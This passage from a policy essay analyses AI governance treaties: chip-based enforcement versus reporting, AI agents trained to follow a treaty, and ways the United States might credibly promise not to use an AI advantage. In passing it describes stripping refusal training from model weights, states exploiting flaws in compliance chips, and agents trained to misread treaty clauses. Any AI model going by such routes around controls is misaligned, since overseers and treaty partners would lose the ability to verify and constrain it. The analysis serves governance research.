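The model also makes cooperation look too easy by treating losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, with both worth 0. States would probably rather lose to a human rival, as the paper acknowledges. If losing is worth 0.4 and the other values stay at 1.5 and 10%, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds 65%, rather than 74%.

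The model also leaves open whether chips should enforce the rules or only report on compliance. Aarne and Petrie think reporting alone would probably be more stable. If one state cheats under a reporting agreement, the other can respond immediately with its own unrestricted machines. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a flaw in the chips can free its own machines while its rival's remain locked. It could then refuse to sign any changes that would unlock the rival's machines. But enforcement would make it harder for everyone to abandon the agreement at once and start a sudden race.

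These calculations cover secret cheating, but not a state that complies fully and refuses to sign the next set of rules until the others compensate it. For that state, the expiry date and the number of signatures matter more than its chance of winning a race.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

A state could also adopt the design proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* and train its AI agents to follow its instructions except where these would violate a particular treaty. If the agents did much of its work, the government would struggle to breach the treaty without them. Rivals might then need less intrusive monitoring, and a leading state's promise to share the benefits of AI might be more believable.

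The treaty's members could change the rule by amending the text, but they would then have to ensure that every agent followed the new version. A single state could change it in practice by retraining its own agents. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The commitment therefore holds only if someone else can check which agents a state is using, or if the state's chips can run only the agreed agents.

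Whoever interprets the treaty has some power to change it. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting AI agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special court or arbitrator. A state that trained its own agents could teach them to read an unclear clause in its favor. An arbitrator could prevent this, but its rulings might gradually alter the terms without every member's consent.

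Even agents that obeyed the treaty perfectly would not stop a state from reopening it. Neither asking for better terms nor leaving under a withdrawal clause violates a treaty, so the agents would presumably help with both. They could make a notice period more reliable, though. If a treaty required four months' notice, the agents would keep following it for those four months, giving the other members time to prepare.

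### Promising not to use an advantage

In the scenario Patell and Guest study, the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. A rival that expects this might attack first. Whether AI could ever give one state that much power is uncertain, but the rival only has to believe that it might.

A one-off expense would do little to prove that the United States has good intentions. Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive state. That state would willingly spend 20 to appear peaceful, because it could still take the 100 later. A penalty that it suffers only if it attacks is more convincing, but the penalty must be at least 100 to remove the temptation.

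A smaller penalty may be enough if the rival is unsure what the United States wants. Suppose the rival would lose 30 units by attacking first and 100 by being dominated. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30%. If promises and safeguards lowered its estimate from 40% to 25%, it would hold back despite serious doubts.

Most of the safeguards that Patell and Guest discuss would leave the United States able to change its mind.

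| Safeguard | Who could remove it later |
|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | The president who made them, or a successor |
| Training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | The developer, perhaps on the government's orders |
| A law giving Congress more say over a first strike | Congress, or a president who found a way around it |
| Chips held abroad | The host and the United States together, or the United States by force |
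| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | The United States, by building others without the restriction |
| Automatic damage to American systems after a first strike | Anyone who could disable the trigger or replace the systems |

Laws are harder to reverse than promises, but their wording can leave gaps. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about any combat operation lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in hours, too short to require consultation. The bill also covered only operations involving members of the armed forces, so a fully automated attack might not have counted.

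If they worked, restricted weapons and automatic penalties would be much harder to evade. But rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no secret, unrestricted versions, and that nobody could trigger the sensors by faking an attack. Patell and Guest describe both ideas as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

Chips abroad are the only item in the table that gives another government a direct say in whether the commitment continues. The host could also use this as leverage, threatening to cut off the chips unless the United States offered it better terms. The United States would therefore have reason to divide the chips among several hosts and keep enough at home to manage without any one of them.
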